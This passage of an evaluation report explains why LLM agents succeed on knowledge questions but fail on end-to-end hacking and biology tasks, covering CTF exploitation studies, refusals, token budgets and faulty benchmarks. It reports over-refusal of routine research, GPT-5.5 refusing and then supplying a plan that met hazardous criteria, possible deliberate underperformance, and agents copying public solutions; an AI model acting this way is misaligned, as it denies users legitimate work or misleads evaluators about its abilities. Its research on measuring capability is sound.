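*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* gives a clearer account of where agents get stuck. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, of the security company Ricerca Security, presented it as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Binary exploitation means attacking a compiled program, usually through mistakes in how it handles memory.

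The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 on 28 capture-the-flag challenges. The challenges came from competitions held after both models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts at each challenge. Two people with at least five years' experience in the field independently read the logs of each failed run and identified the last stage the agent had completed. They settled disagreements by discussion.

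| Stage reached, out of 28 challenges | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Confirmed it with a working demonstration | 26 | 26 |
| Obtained a memory address | 15 | 18 |
| Gained the control needed for the attack | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

The largest drop came when the agents needed a memory address. Modern operating systems load a program at different addresses each time it runs, so an attacker often has to make the program reveal an address before taking it over. In one challenge, Codex skipped this step. It gained control of where the program would jump next but had no valid address to use, so the program crashed. Codex had to redesign the attack and ran out of time.

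Whether this was a failure of domain knowledge depends on what the term includes. Address randomisation is a standard topic in computer security, and GPT-5.3 could very probably have explained it. If domain knowledge means only knowing facts, Codex had it and planned badly. If it also includes recognising when a fact applies, Codex lacked some of it, like Ryle's student who accepts every premise but does not draw the conclusion. Koyalwar's audit also found that agents usually got stuck after finding the flaw, but classed those failures as failures of execution.

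Another common failure is easier to attribute to missing expertise. In some challenges, triggering the flaw silently damaged the program's record of which memory was free, and later steps failed for no obvious reason. In one of these, Claude Code did not recognise the cause and kept repeating the same approach. An experienced attacker who had seen similar crashes might have suspected the damage. But Fujiwara and colleagues propose giving agents tools to inspect memory at each stage. If such a tool were enough, the agent had lacked information about the program more than knowledge of the field.

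Two follow-up experiments suggest that part of the gap came from limited time and a failure to learn from mistakes. When the researchers gave the agents two hours for the challenges they had not solved, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 solved challenges and Codex's from 16 to 23. The agents received no new facts with the extra time, so they must already have known enough to solve the additional challenges, or have been able to work out the rest. Some of the gain may have come from trying again.

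For eight of the hardest challenges, the researchers gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. Supporters of masked competence can point out that nobody added outside knowledge, but critics can reply that the agents learned about the task from experience, which is how people acquire practical knowledge. The hardest heap and kernel challenges, which involve a program's dynamically managed memory and the core of the operating system, remained unsolved even with the extra time, and they are the most likely cases of a real lack of expertise.

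Hints from a helper could show whether an agent lacks knowledge that the task needs. If the agent succeeds after being told "check that your plan has no missing steps", it already had the knowledge. If it succeeds only after being told "get a memory address first", it lacked either the fact or the ability to see that it applied.

### What a written test can capture

Test designers have tried to measure tacit knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, covers some of what scientists need to know when troubleshooting experiments, as does the Virology Capabilities Test.

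OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished set of questions that the company wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. An outsider would have to track down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers, or know people in the field, to answer the tacit-knowledge questions. Only people who have tried a protocol are supposed to know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. All the models OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none beat 80%, the score for experts' consensus answers.

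These results weaken the simplest version of the knowledge argument, that models have only textbook knowledge. The models answered many questions that their writers had designed to be obscure to outsiders, so the models must have either acquired the knowledge from unusual sources or inferred it.

But such questions mainly test relational tacit knowledge. If an outsider can get an answer by contacting a paper's author, the author can put that knowledge into words, even if few people have it. ABC-Bench's screening task, which has no published protocol, suggests that models still have trouble when even this kind of knowledge is missing from the literature.

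Bodily skill is harder to test in writing. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that almost every step in biology involves moving liquid, which people learn by watching others and practising. A model's description of how to hold a pipette doesn't show whether it could control one. The right adjustment may also depend on one laboratory's water or equipment, and a question writer cannot prepare an answer for every laboratory. Experts also have habits they don't know about, and no one can write questions about those.

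Turning expert knowledge into a question changes it, even when experts can state that knowledge. Suppose a test question about Collins's laser mentions that the capacitor sits on the bench, far from the electrode. A model that knows some electronics could then identify the long wire as the problem. But the physicists who worked from the circuit diagram did not realise that the capacitor's position mattered, so the question writer has already done the part that those physicists found difficult.

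A question writer could make the test fairer by hiding the clue among hundreds of irrelevant details. But the writer would still have to know which details to include, and the model would still know that one of them was wrong. To test whether a model can notice the problem unprompted, evaluators would have to run an agentic evaluation, in which the model inspects the laser, or a faithful simulation of it, and chooses what to measure.

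## The case that the two scores cannot be compared directly

The masked competence and knowledge shortfall explanations both assume that the gap between answering and acting is real. Some of it may instead come from how evaluators built and ran the tests. They usually compare a question set with a task that differs in material, scoring rule and expert baseline. The model may also refuse more often on one test than the other, or run out of tokens. Any of these can change a score by ten points or more.

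### Different material and answer formats

A model that answers virology questions well but designs plasmids badly may know more about viruses than about plasmids. Scores differ even between similar question sets. GPT-5.5 scored about 13 points higher on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test than on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though SecureBio modelled the first test on the second. If one of the two had been an agentic evaluation, readers might have mistaken that difference for a gap between what the model knows and what it can do.

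The answer format can affect a score as much as the subject does. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two versions of the virology test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer per question. When they had to select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Small changes to the question set may explain part of the drop. Both versions only required the models to answer questions.

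### Experts' scores fall too

A model's score may fall from one test to another because the second test is harder for everyone. Evaluators can check this by comparing the model's drop with that of experts.

Suppose a model scores 83% on UK AISI's troubleshooting questions, about as well as the best models in late 2025. It scores 51% on ABC-Bench's robot task, the lowest score of any model Liu and colleagues tested.

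| | Troubleshooting questions | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 83% | 51% |
| Experts | 44% | 20% |
| Model's lead in percentage points | 39 | 31 |
| Model's score divided by experts' score | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The model's raw score drops by 32 points from the questions to the task, and the experts' score drops by 24, so the model loses only 8 points more than they do. If evaluators divide the model's score by the experts' score instead, the gap reverses, because the model does 1.9 times as well as the experts on the questions and 2.6 times as well on the task. Comparing the model with experts can also make a gap larger. If experts had scored 90% on the robot task, the model would have gone from far ahead of them to far behind.

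The reversal depends on an imprecise estimate of how well biologists do the robot task. Only nine completed it, and their average score of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.09. The true average for biologists like them could plausibly be 0.38. The model would then do only 1.3 times as well as the experts, a smaller relative lead than it has on the questions. The experts in the two columns are also different people, recruited by different organisations.

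The biologists and the models in ABC-Bench did not take quite the same test either. The biologists' instructions included more hints, such as how long the overlaps between DNA fragments should be. Liu and colleagues also corrected simple syntax errors in the biologists' code, such as wrong indentation, before scoring it. But the biologists got no feedback between tasks, and Liu and colleagues suspect the biologists would have spent more time checking their work if they had received feedback early on. It is unclear whether a fairer test would raise or lower the biologists' baseline score.

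Human baselines for question sets can also be unreliable. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks for questions about images, of which 49 had a human baseline and only one stated how long people had to answer.

### Refusals

Liu and colleagues left refused samples out of their scores. The table shows how the scores on ABC-Bench's fragment design task would change if each refusal counted as a zero. The biologists averaged 0.33.

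| Model | Samples refused | Refusal-corrected score | Score with refusals as zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused nothing on the robot task and scored 0.90. If refusals counted as zeros, it would seem less than half as good at designing DNA fragments as at programming the robot, but it was slightly better at designing fragments on the samples it answered.

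Refusal-corrected scores also have problems. A model may refuse the items that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. Refusals can also be incomplete. GPT-5.5 at least partly refused 23% of samples on ABC-Bench's screening task, but SecureBio found that it typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On most tasks in ABLE, SecureBio's protein design benchmark, it refused in most runs. On the planning task, it stated a refusal in every run, then often offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the marking criteria. Counting those runs as zeros would understate how much the model revealed, and excluding them would leave no runs to score.

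GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions, so refusals lowered its results on tasks but not on that question set. For other models, refusals lowered results on questions instead. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens but never refused the robot task.

Models also refuse a lot of ordinary research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies. One was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Another 46 tasks were fictional requests that concealed a hazard, for example in an attached protein sequence. Across 16 combinations of model and scaffold, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

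Most of these refusals came from the developer's filter, which can block a request before the model starts work. With one scaffold, the filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. A blocked request doesn't show what the model could have done. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with such filters switched off, so its results are not comparable with those of an evaluator who left them on.

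Wintermute and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can make a whole task fail. A model with a 2% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps would refuse at some point in a third of its runs, but it would refuse only 2% of single questions. A model can also underperform on purpose without refusing openly, and its low score then looks like inability.

### Token budgets

Evaluators limit how many tokens an agent can use, partly to control costs. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model the institute tested completed its 32-step range, The Last Ones, with a limit of less than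 30 million tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much models benefit from larger compute budgets. Their main experiment tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. When a model's working history grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. Models could submit any number of answers, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

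| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
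| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets were already large. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench both consist of questions that models answer without tools, yet scores rose a lot on one and hardly at all on the other. A tight budget can therefore lower question scores as well as task scores, so evaluators cannot assume that it always makes the gap between them look larger.

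On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens raised scores by 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were correct and by 8.3 points when they did not. Such feedback is realistic in cybersecurity, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, but a biologist may have to wait days to find out whether a cloning protocol has.

Token budgets had a large effect on performance in hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed UK AISI's results for ten models on capture-the-flag challenges, and every model was still improving when it reached the limit of 50 million tokens. UK AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a person about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and one that would take about 14 hours when limited to 50 million.

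The change could affect a safety decision. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which many attackers could afford.

Budgets matter less once a task has become easy for a model. By May 2026, for example, the longest of UK AISI's self-contained hacking tasks had become easy for the best models.

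### Scoring rules and faulty tasks

All-or-nothing scoring lowers results on end-to-end tasks, and it would also lower results on knowledge tests. Suppose evaluators sorted questions into groups of ten and counted a group only if the model answered all ten correctly. A model that gets 83% of questions right would pass only about 16% of the groups, assuming its errors are independent, even though its knowledge would be the same.

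Agentic evaluations also have more parts that can go wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for trusting a score. An agent should pass only if it has completed the task, and it should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper checked, seven had flaws under the first condition and seven under the second.

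Some faults in tests make agents look worse than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which performance rose by 10% after researchers installed missing Python packages. It also reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer service benchmark. In some of those 25, the answer key required the agent to break the airline's written policy.

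BixBench, which asks agents to analyse biological data, has similar problems. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that experts had to revise 17 questions in a subset of 50, and that 21 of the 24 faults were in the instructions. For example, one question asked for an analysis that biologists can do in two ways, without specifying which. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) reviewed 205 BixBench tasks and found five reasons why an agent's answer might differ from the official one. Only one was agent error. The others were vague instructions, questions that did not match the reference solution, changes in software or databases, and faulty data. The report presents a new agent, so its creators had a reason to blame the benchmark, but the experts' revisions support part of their complaint.

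Broken tasks are sometimes less common. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), they accounted for only seven of the recorded failures, or 4.7%. Some of those tasks sent agents to search engines that no longer worked.

Other faults make agents look better than they are, so correcting them would widen the gap. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline benchmark's tasks, because some requests were impossible and the correct response was to change nothing. Applying their checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, removed 33 percentage points of overestimated performance. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter, stopped without writing the required summary, and got a perfect score.

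Agents can also find solutions the designers did not intend. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the exact answers to Cybench challenges in online write-ups. The exploit scripts for Argus, the benchmark in Koyalwar's audit, were also public.

Even a correct result may be of little practical use. In *Research Update* (2025) by METR, which evaluates AI models, agents attempted 18 real software tasks. They often wrote working code that the projects could not use without changes, because its tests, formatting or general quality were poor. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do real work.

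### What developers' reports leave out

Outsiders can correct for these differences only if developers describe their tests in enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report any important differences between the test the model took and the one people took.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because the reports were unusually detailed. None gave an example question, fully described the elicitation, or specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong. All three reports came out before the standard, so developers may have improved their reporting since then.

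The Gemini report also left out expert scores. Reed and colleagues added them from other sources and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But they note that on the virology test, experts had to select every correct statement, while Gemini had to pick only one answer. Readers could not have discovered this difference from the original report.

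### Gaps that remain after these corrections

Measurement cannot explain the gap between documented procedures and tasks with no published method. Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing on ABC-Bench and had more tools for the screening task than for fragment design, but it scored 0.96 on fragment design and 0.39 on screening. The biologists' average fell much less, from 0.33 to 0.22, so the model went from 2.9 times their score to 1.8 times. Neither refusals nor the general difficulty of the task can explain the model's larger drop. Both tasks required action, however, so the gap is between two kinds of work rather than between knowledge and execution.

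More lenient scoring would not remove the failures of scientific judgement. Partial credit would raise the scores of the BenchBench-Cloning designs that left out a control, but those experiments would still not rule out the alternative explanation. The agents in GeneBench-Pro would still have failed to act on the warning signs they noticed.

Larger token budgets would not fix many of the failures in McFadyen and colleagues' study. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsuccessful attempts ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting similar answers. On UK AISI's 32-step range, Mythos Preview's average progress levelled off short of full completion before the 100-million-token limit. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no such plateau in seven earlier models, so limited budgets may explain more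 of those models' failures than of Mythos Preview's.

Unreliability is harder to classify. GPT-6 Astra failed in most of its cloning attempts but solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. If one success is enough to show an ability, much of the apparent gap comes from the scoring rule, but the gap is real if the user needs a protocol that works the first time. Astra's failure to solve the other 14 tasks is a gap by either standard, unless some of those tasks were faulty.

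Strict scoring is also unlikely to explain the low threat-hunting scores, because models got credit for each malicious event they found. But without a human baseline, the size of the gap between knowledge and task performance is uncertain.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison would test the same version of a model on the same domain content, with the same safeguard settings. The same experts would take both tests under the same conditions as the model, including access to reference material and time to check their work. Evaluators would apply the same scoring rule to both tests and publish scores with refusals excluded and with refusals counted as zeros. They would also confirm that each task is solvable and read the logs to check whether the agent solved it as intended.

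A long task needs more tokens, so giving both tests the same number would be unfair. Evaluators should instead raise each test's token limit until its score stops improving.

The scaffold should stay the same when both tests need one. *BIABench* (2026) cites a study of biomedical data analysis in which changing the scaffold affected scores more than a generation of model progress did. But in Agents' Last Exam, scores varied much more between models than between scaffolds, so evaluators cannot know in advance how much the choice of scaffold will matter.

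Tests also differ in how much they specify for the model, which is harder to hold constant. *BixBench3* (2026) gives agents large analyses from published biology papers and specifies which method to use, because an agent that chose a different but valid method could otherwise get a low score. This makes the scoring fairer, but the benchmark then cannot test whether an agent would choose a suitable method. If agents fail mainly because they choose bad methods, specifying the method will remove much of the gap that evaluators wanted to measure.

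## Tests that separate knowledge from execution

A success rate shows how often an agent fails, but not why. An agent that designs a working plasmid in 20% of its attempts may know all the necessary biology but make execution mistakes in most long jobs (masked competence), or it may work carefully but lack facts that most of the tasks require (a knowledge shortfall). Evaluators can tell these apart by supplying either the knowledge or the execution and measuring how much the success rate rises.

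### One success rate and two unknowns

Let k be the chance that a model has the domain knowledge a task needs, and let e be the chance that it completes the task if it has that knowledge. Its success rate, s, is then:

s = k × e

Many pairs of k and e give a success rate of 0.2. A model with k = 0.9 and e = 0.22 has the knowledge for nearly every task but usually fails to finish. A model with k = 0.25 and e = 0.8 has the knowledge for few tasks but finishes most of those.

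Two more runs can distinguish these models. In one, evaluators give the model all the knowledge the task needs. This raises k to 1, so the success rate estimates e. In the other, reliable software or a person carries out whatever the model decides to do. This raises e to 1, so the success rate estimates k.

| | Knows a lot, executes badly | Knows little, executes well |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (k) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
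| Execution (e) | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Success in an ordinary run | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Success with the knowledge supplied | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Success with the execution taken over | 0.90 | 0.25 |

A manual would barely help the first model, but it would make the second one four times as successful.

A complete experiment would also include a run with both kinds of help, in which the model should succeed nearly every time. If it doesn't, either some tasks are faulty or the help was not good enough. None of the experiments described here includes all four runs on the same tasks.

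### Where the simple product breaks down

Averages over many tasks can mislead, because the tasks a model knows most about are often the easiest to carry out. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. The model has the knowledge for every easy task and completes 40% of them. It lacks the knowledge for the hard tasks and would fail them all even with a manual. Its overall success rate is 20%. Supplying the knowledge leaves the rate at 20%, and taking over the execution raises it to 50%. Multiplying 20% by 50% gives 10%, which is half the true rate. A mismatch like this suggests that the benchmark mixes different kinds of task.

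An agent can also learn as it works. The agents in Fujiwara and colleagues' study of binary exploitation did much better after reading the logs of their own failed attempts. An agent that runs good experiments learns more, so k depends partly on e.

Sometimes a model can recall a fact when asked but does not recall it during a task that requires it. Evaluators have to decide whether to count this as a failure of knowledge or of execution. Supplying the fact cannot settle the question, because it also reminds the model to use the fact.

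Finally, a single addition can supply both kinds of help, as a manual does if it lists the steps in order.

### The same biology with and without code

*Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026) describes DISSECT, a benchmark built to separate biological knowledge from the ability to use tools. It has nine tasks and includes two matched pairs, one in molecular biology and one in reasoning about biosecurity. Both versions in a pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires the model to write and run code.

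Some models scored close to the maximum when the task required no code and close to zero when it did. These models have the biological knowledge, so k is close to 1 and their failures must have another cause. This is the most direct evidence for masked competence in biology. The ranking of the models could also change between the two versions of the task, so an evaluator who used only one might pick the wrong model as the most capable.

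Poor execution may not explain the whole drop, however. Some models refused a task when they had access to tools but answered it when the tools were gone. Refusals add another factor to the equation. If r is the chance that the model refuses, then:

s = (1 − r) × k × e

If a model refuses more often when it has tools, its score falls even though k and e stay the same.

Tools also made some results worse on tasks that mainly required reasoning. A model might score higher without tools because it avoids difficult programming or because the tools were a distraction.

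DISSECT's main limitation is its small sample of only two matched pairs. One badly designed task could cause a large drop or change the ranking. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say their conclusions hold only if the findings generalise. The results show that a model can have the knowledge and still fail almost completely, but not how often this happens across biology.

### Choosing biological tools and running them

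In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could choose specialised biology software and then run it. The RAND study covers seven models released between February and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The researchers first asked the agents which program would be most useful for a given purpose. They wrote 32 plain questions about what programs do, such as which one generates protein structures, and 29 that described a scenario with a particular organism or protein and a goal. The agents could search the web, and they answered each question both by choosing from 53 options and in their own words.

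Many models scored about 80% or higher on the plain questions, but mostly between 30% and 70% on the scenario questions. This could mean that models can answer questions about what the programs do but have trouble choosing when to use them. But the researchers wrote the two sets separately, so the scenario questions may have been harder. The scenarios also involved riskier goals, which led to more refusals. Refusals don't explain the whole difference, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the scenarios. Both sets only required models to name a program, so neither tested whether they could run one.

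Lee and colleagues tested that separately, with two programs they had already installed. One predicts which mutations could help a virus escape antibodies. The researchers removed the tables of results from the program's published paper and files, then asked the agents to recompute them. The other designs proteins, and the agents used it to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein and an influenza virus protein. The researchers checked whether the agents had used the program properly and produced valid output, but not whether the new proteins would work.

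Models that did not refuse were often successful, but few succeeded in all ten attempts. Many failed attempts followed a sensible approach until a single mistake in handling data or working alone. Three examples come from the protein design task:

- GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a protein that did not start with methionine, the amino acid with which cells normally begin a protein. The mistake was visible in its own output.
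- Grok 4.3 often abandoned the task because the computer had no graphics processor, although its instructions said that it did not need one.
- Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked gaps in a file describing the original protein, so its new protein had the wrong length.

The first two mistakes are good evidence of general weaknesses, because GPT-5.5 almost certainly knows how proteins start and Grok's mistake had nothing to do with biology. Opus's mistake is harder to classify, since people who work with such files learn to expect gaps.

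The researchers also varied the amount of biological detail in the prompts, using up to four levels. If the agents had failed because they lacked knowledge, more detail should have helped. But it did not reliably improve the results, and on the influenza protein, many models did worse.

This result is weak evidence against a knowledge shortfall because most of the added detail did not address the mistakes the agents were making. Telling an agent more about a program's purpose will not help if the agent has misread a data file. To estimate e, evaluators have to supply the knowledge the agent lacks, because other facts leave k unchanged.

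The extra information did help when it addressed a common error. Some prompts for the fluorescent protein said how long the new protein should be. This eliminated a main cause of failure, and many agents then met every biological requirement. The most detailed prompt also listed the amino acids the protein needed to work, and nearly all attempts preserved them.

For the influenza protein, the most common error was relying on an incomplete source of data. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra detail drew the agents' attention to that source, which would explain why the agents did worse with the longer prompts. Refusals by the strongest models also make these results hard to interpret.

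Even the successful hint about length does not show why the agents had failed. An agent might not have known the correct length, or it might have been able to work it out but never checked. The hint would fix either problem. A prompt that said only "check that the length is correct" could have shown which problem an agent had.

### Telling an agent about the flaw

In cybersecurity, researchers have tested how much it helps to tell an agent about the flaw it should find. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent receives a program's source code and must write an input that crashes the program by triggering the flaw.

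The benchmark gives the agent one of four levels of information. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the code. The standard level adds a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, that covers its type, cause and approximate location. The next level adds a record of where the program crashed, and the easiest adds the developers' repair.

An agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks without the description and about 9.4% with it. Its success rate rose further on the easier levels. When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best systems solved only about 20% of the standard tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. The company notes that most published results still come from the level that includes the description.

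The drop from 9.4% to 3.5% does not measure a lack of security knowledge, because even an expert would have to search for a flaw in an unfamiliar program. The description therefore saves the agent work as well as giving it information.

The scoring also exaggerates the drop. An agent succeeds only if its input triggers the intended flaw, so an agent that hasn't been told which flaw that is fails if it finds a different real one. The more informative result is that GPT-4.1 still failed on about 90% of the tasks when it had the description, so finding the flaw was not the only obstacle.

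The same research group later built *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers more of the work and uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. In the easier version, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and a log of the crash, and must repair the flaw. In the end-to-end version, it must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair it without breaking the program. Any real flaw counts, but the researchers also recorded how often the repair fixed the intended one.

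| Model and cost limit per task | Repair with the crash supplied | End-to-end, any flaw | End-to-end, intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4, $10 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

The Opus 4.5 results come from an earlier version of the benchmark with 615 tasks, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

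All the models were good at repairing a flaw once they had the crash, but they differed in how often they could find and trigger one, which was the main difference between them. For Opus 4.6, the gap between repairing a supplied flaw and doing the whole job was 46 percentage points with the $10 budget limit and 23 points without it. Like the extra time in Fujiwara and colleagues' study, the larger budget helped without adding any outside facts.

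Feedback helped too. With no cost limit, Opus 4.5 completed 34.1% of the end-to-end tasks on its first attempt. The researchers then gave the model a summary of each failed attempt and an explanation of why it failed, and a second try at those tasks raised the total to 41.2%. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to the feedback, because agents that retried without it tended to repeat their mistakes.

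These results also show that multiplying the success rates for separate steps can underestimate success on the whole task. GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of the end-to-end tasks and repaired the flaw in 87.1% of the tasks where it was given a crash. If these abilities were independent, it would complete about 59% of the end-to-end tasks, but it completed 65.9%. When it had produced a crash, it completed the task 97% of the time. The flaws it could find were probably easier to repair, or finding a flaw may have given it information that helped with the repair.

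Shi and colleagues read a sample of Opus 4.5's runs and found both general weaknesses and gaps in knowledge among the failures. In some runs, the agent filled its context with long files or gave up after a few ideas. In others, it lacked specialised knowledge of subjects such as cryptography or how software imitates a processor.

### When the clue contains the answer

Evaluators learn little from giving a model extra information if that information reveals the answer. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, asked models to identify which of seven cipher families had been used to encrypt a file. Three commercial systems were right 71.7% of the time when they could see information about the file, such as its name, but only 30.8% of the time when they saw just the encrypted contents. Random guessing would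 be right 14.3% of the time.

The 71.7% score is not an estimate of e, because a file's name may include the name of the cipher, and a model that reads it there has not identified anything from the encrypted data. If evaluators treated the file information as supplied knowledge, they might mistake the score for evidence that the models can identify ciphers well once they know enough.

The low score without file information is also hard to interpret. Good encryption makes data look random, so even an expert may find few clues in it. Those that remain are mainly the file's size and the way the cipher pads data to fill a block. A conventional statistical classifier used such features to identify 69.2% of files correctly.

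Ibrahim and Salama warn that comparing the classifier with the language models does not isolate one cause for the difference between them. The classifier learned from labelled examples and received measurements the researchers had chosen, while the models received the encrypted data as text. Giving agents analysis tools recovered only part of the accuracy they had lost, and making models write out their reasoning did not help.

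Neither version of the test involves a long task, so the test cannot separate knowledge from execution. It is more useful for showing that question scores can mislead. If a model's accuracy falls by 41 points when a label is removed, its original score was a poor measure of what it could do with unlabelled data.

### Supplying the facts and the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to find its number and add it to a running total. The model did not have to remember any outside facts or decide what to do next, so k was 1 in the equation and every failure was a failure of execution.

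The researchers tested several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of models that anyone can download. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of making at least one mistake by the fifteenth.

Small errors add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is therefore:

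n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance at about 693 steps. A question set would barely distinguish these two models, so models can improve greatly at long tasks while their question scores hardly change, as happened between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in biology.

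The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays the same, but the models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of each model's earlier answers. When they inserted more wrong answers, the model made more mistakes later. Very large models showed the same effect, although they had little trouble with a long, error-free record. The researchers also report the effect in more realistic tests of agents.

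An early mistake can therefore make later ones more likely, so e is not a fixed property of a model. A failed run can also make a model look less capable than it is, because by the end it may be making mistakes that it would not make if given the same step on its own.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, but prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not remove it. Reasoning did let models do far more steps in a single reply. In a test of how many numbers a model could add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six.

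These figures are for 2025 models and are out of date. Newer models trained to reason may also be unaffected by their earlier mistakes, but Sinha and colleagues showed this only for Qwen3. The experiment still shows that a model can fail because a task is long, even when it has all the knowledge it needs and a complete plan.

The addition task used by Sinha and colleagues cannot show how often models fail to carry out real work they have the knowledge to do. Adding numbers involves no difficult choices, and the models received no sign that a total was wrong, whereas an agent that writes code may get an error message and recover. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

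### Taking over the commands

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, took the opposite approach and had software handle much of the execution. They tested whether models could plan attacks on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The model chose from five broad actions, such as scanning a network, instead of typing commands. Prewritten software carried out each action, and other software tracked what the model had discovered.

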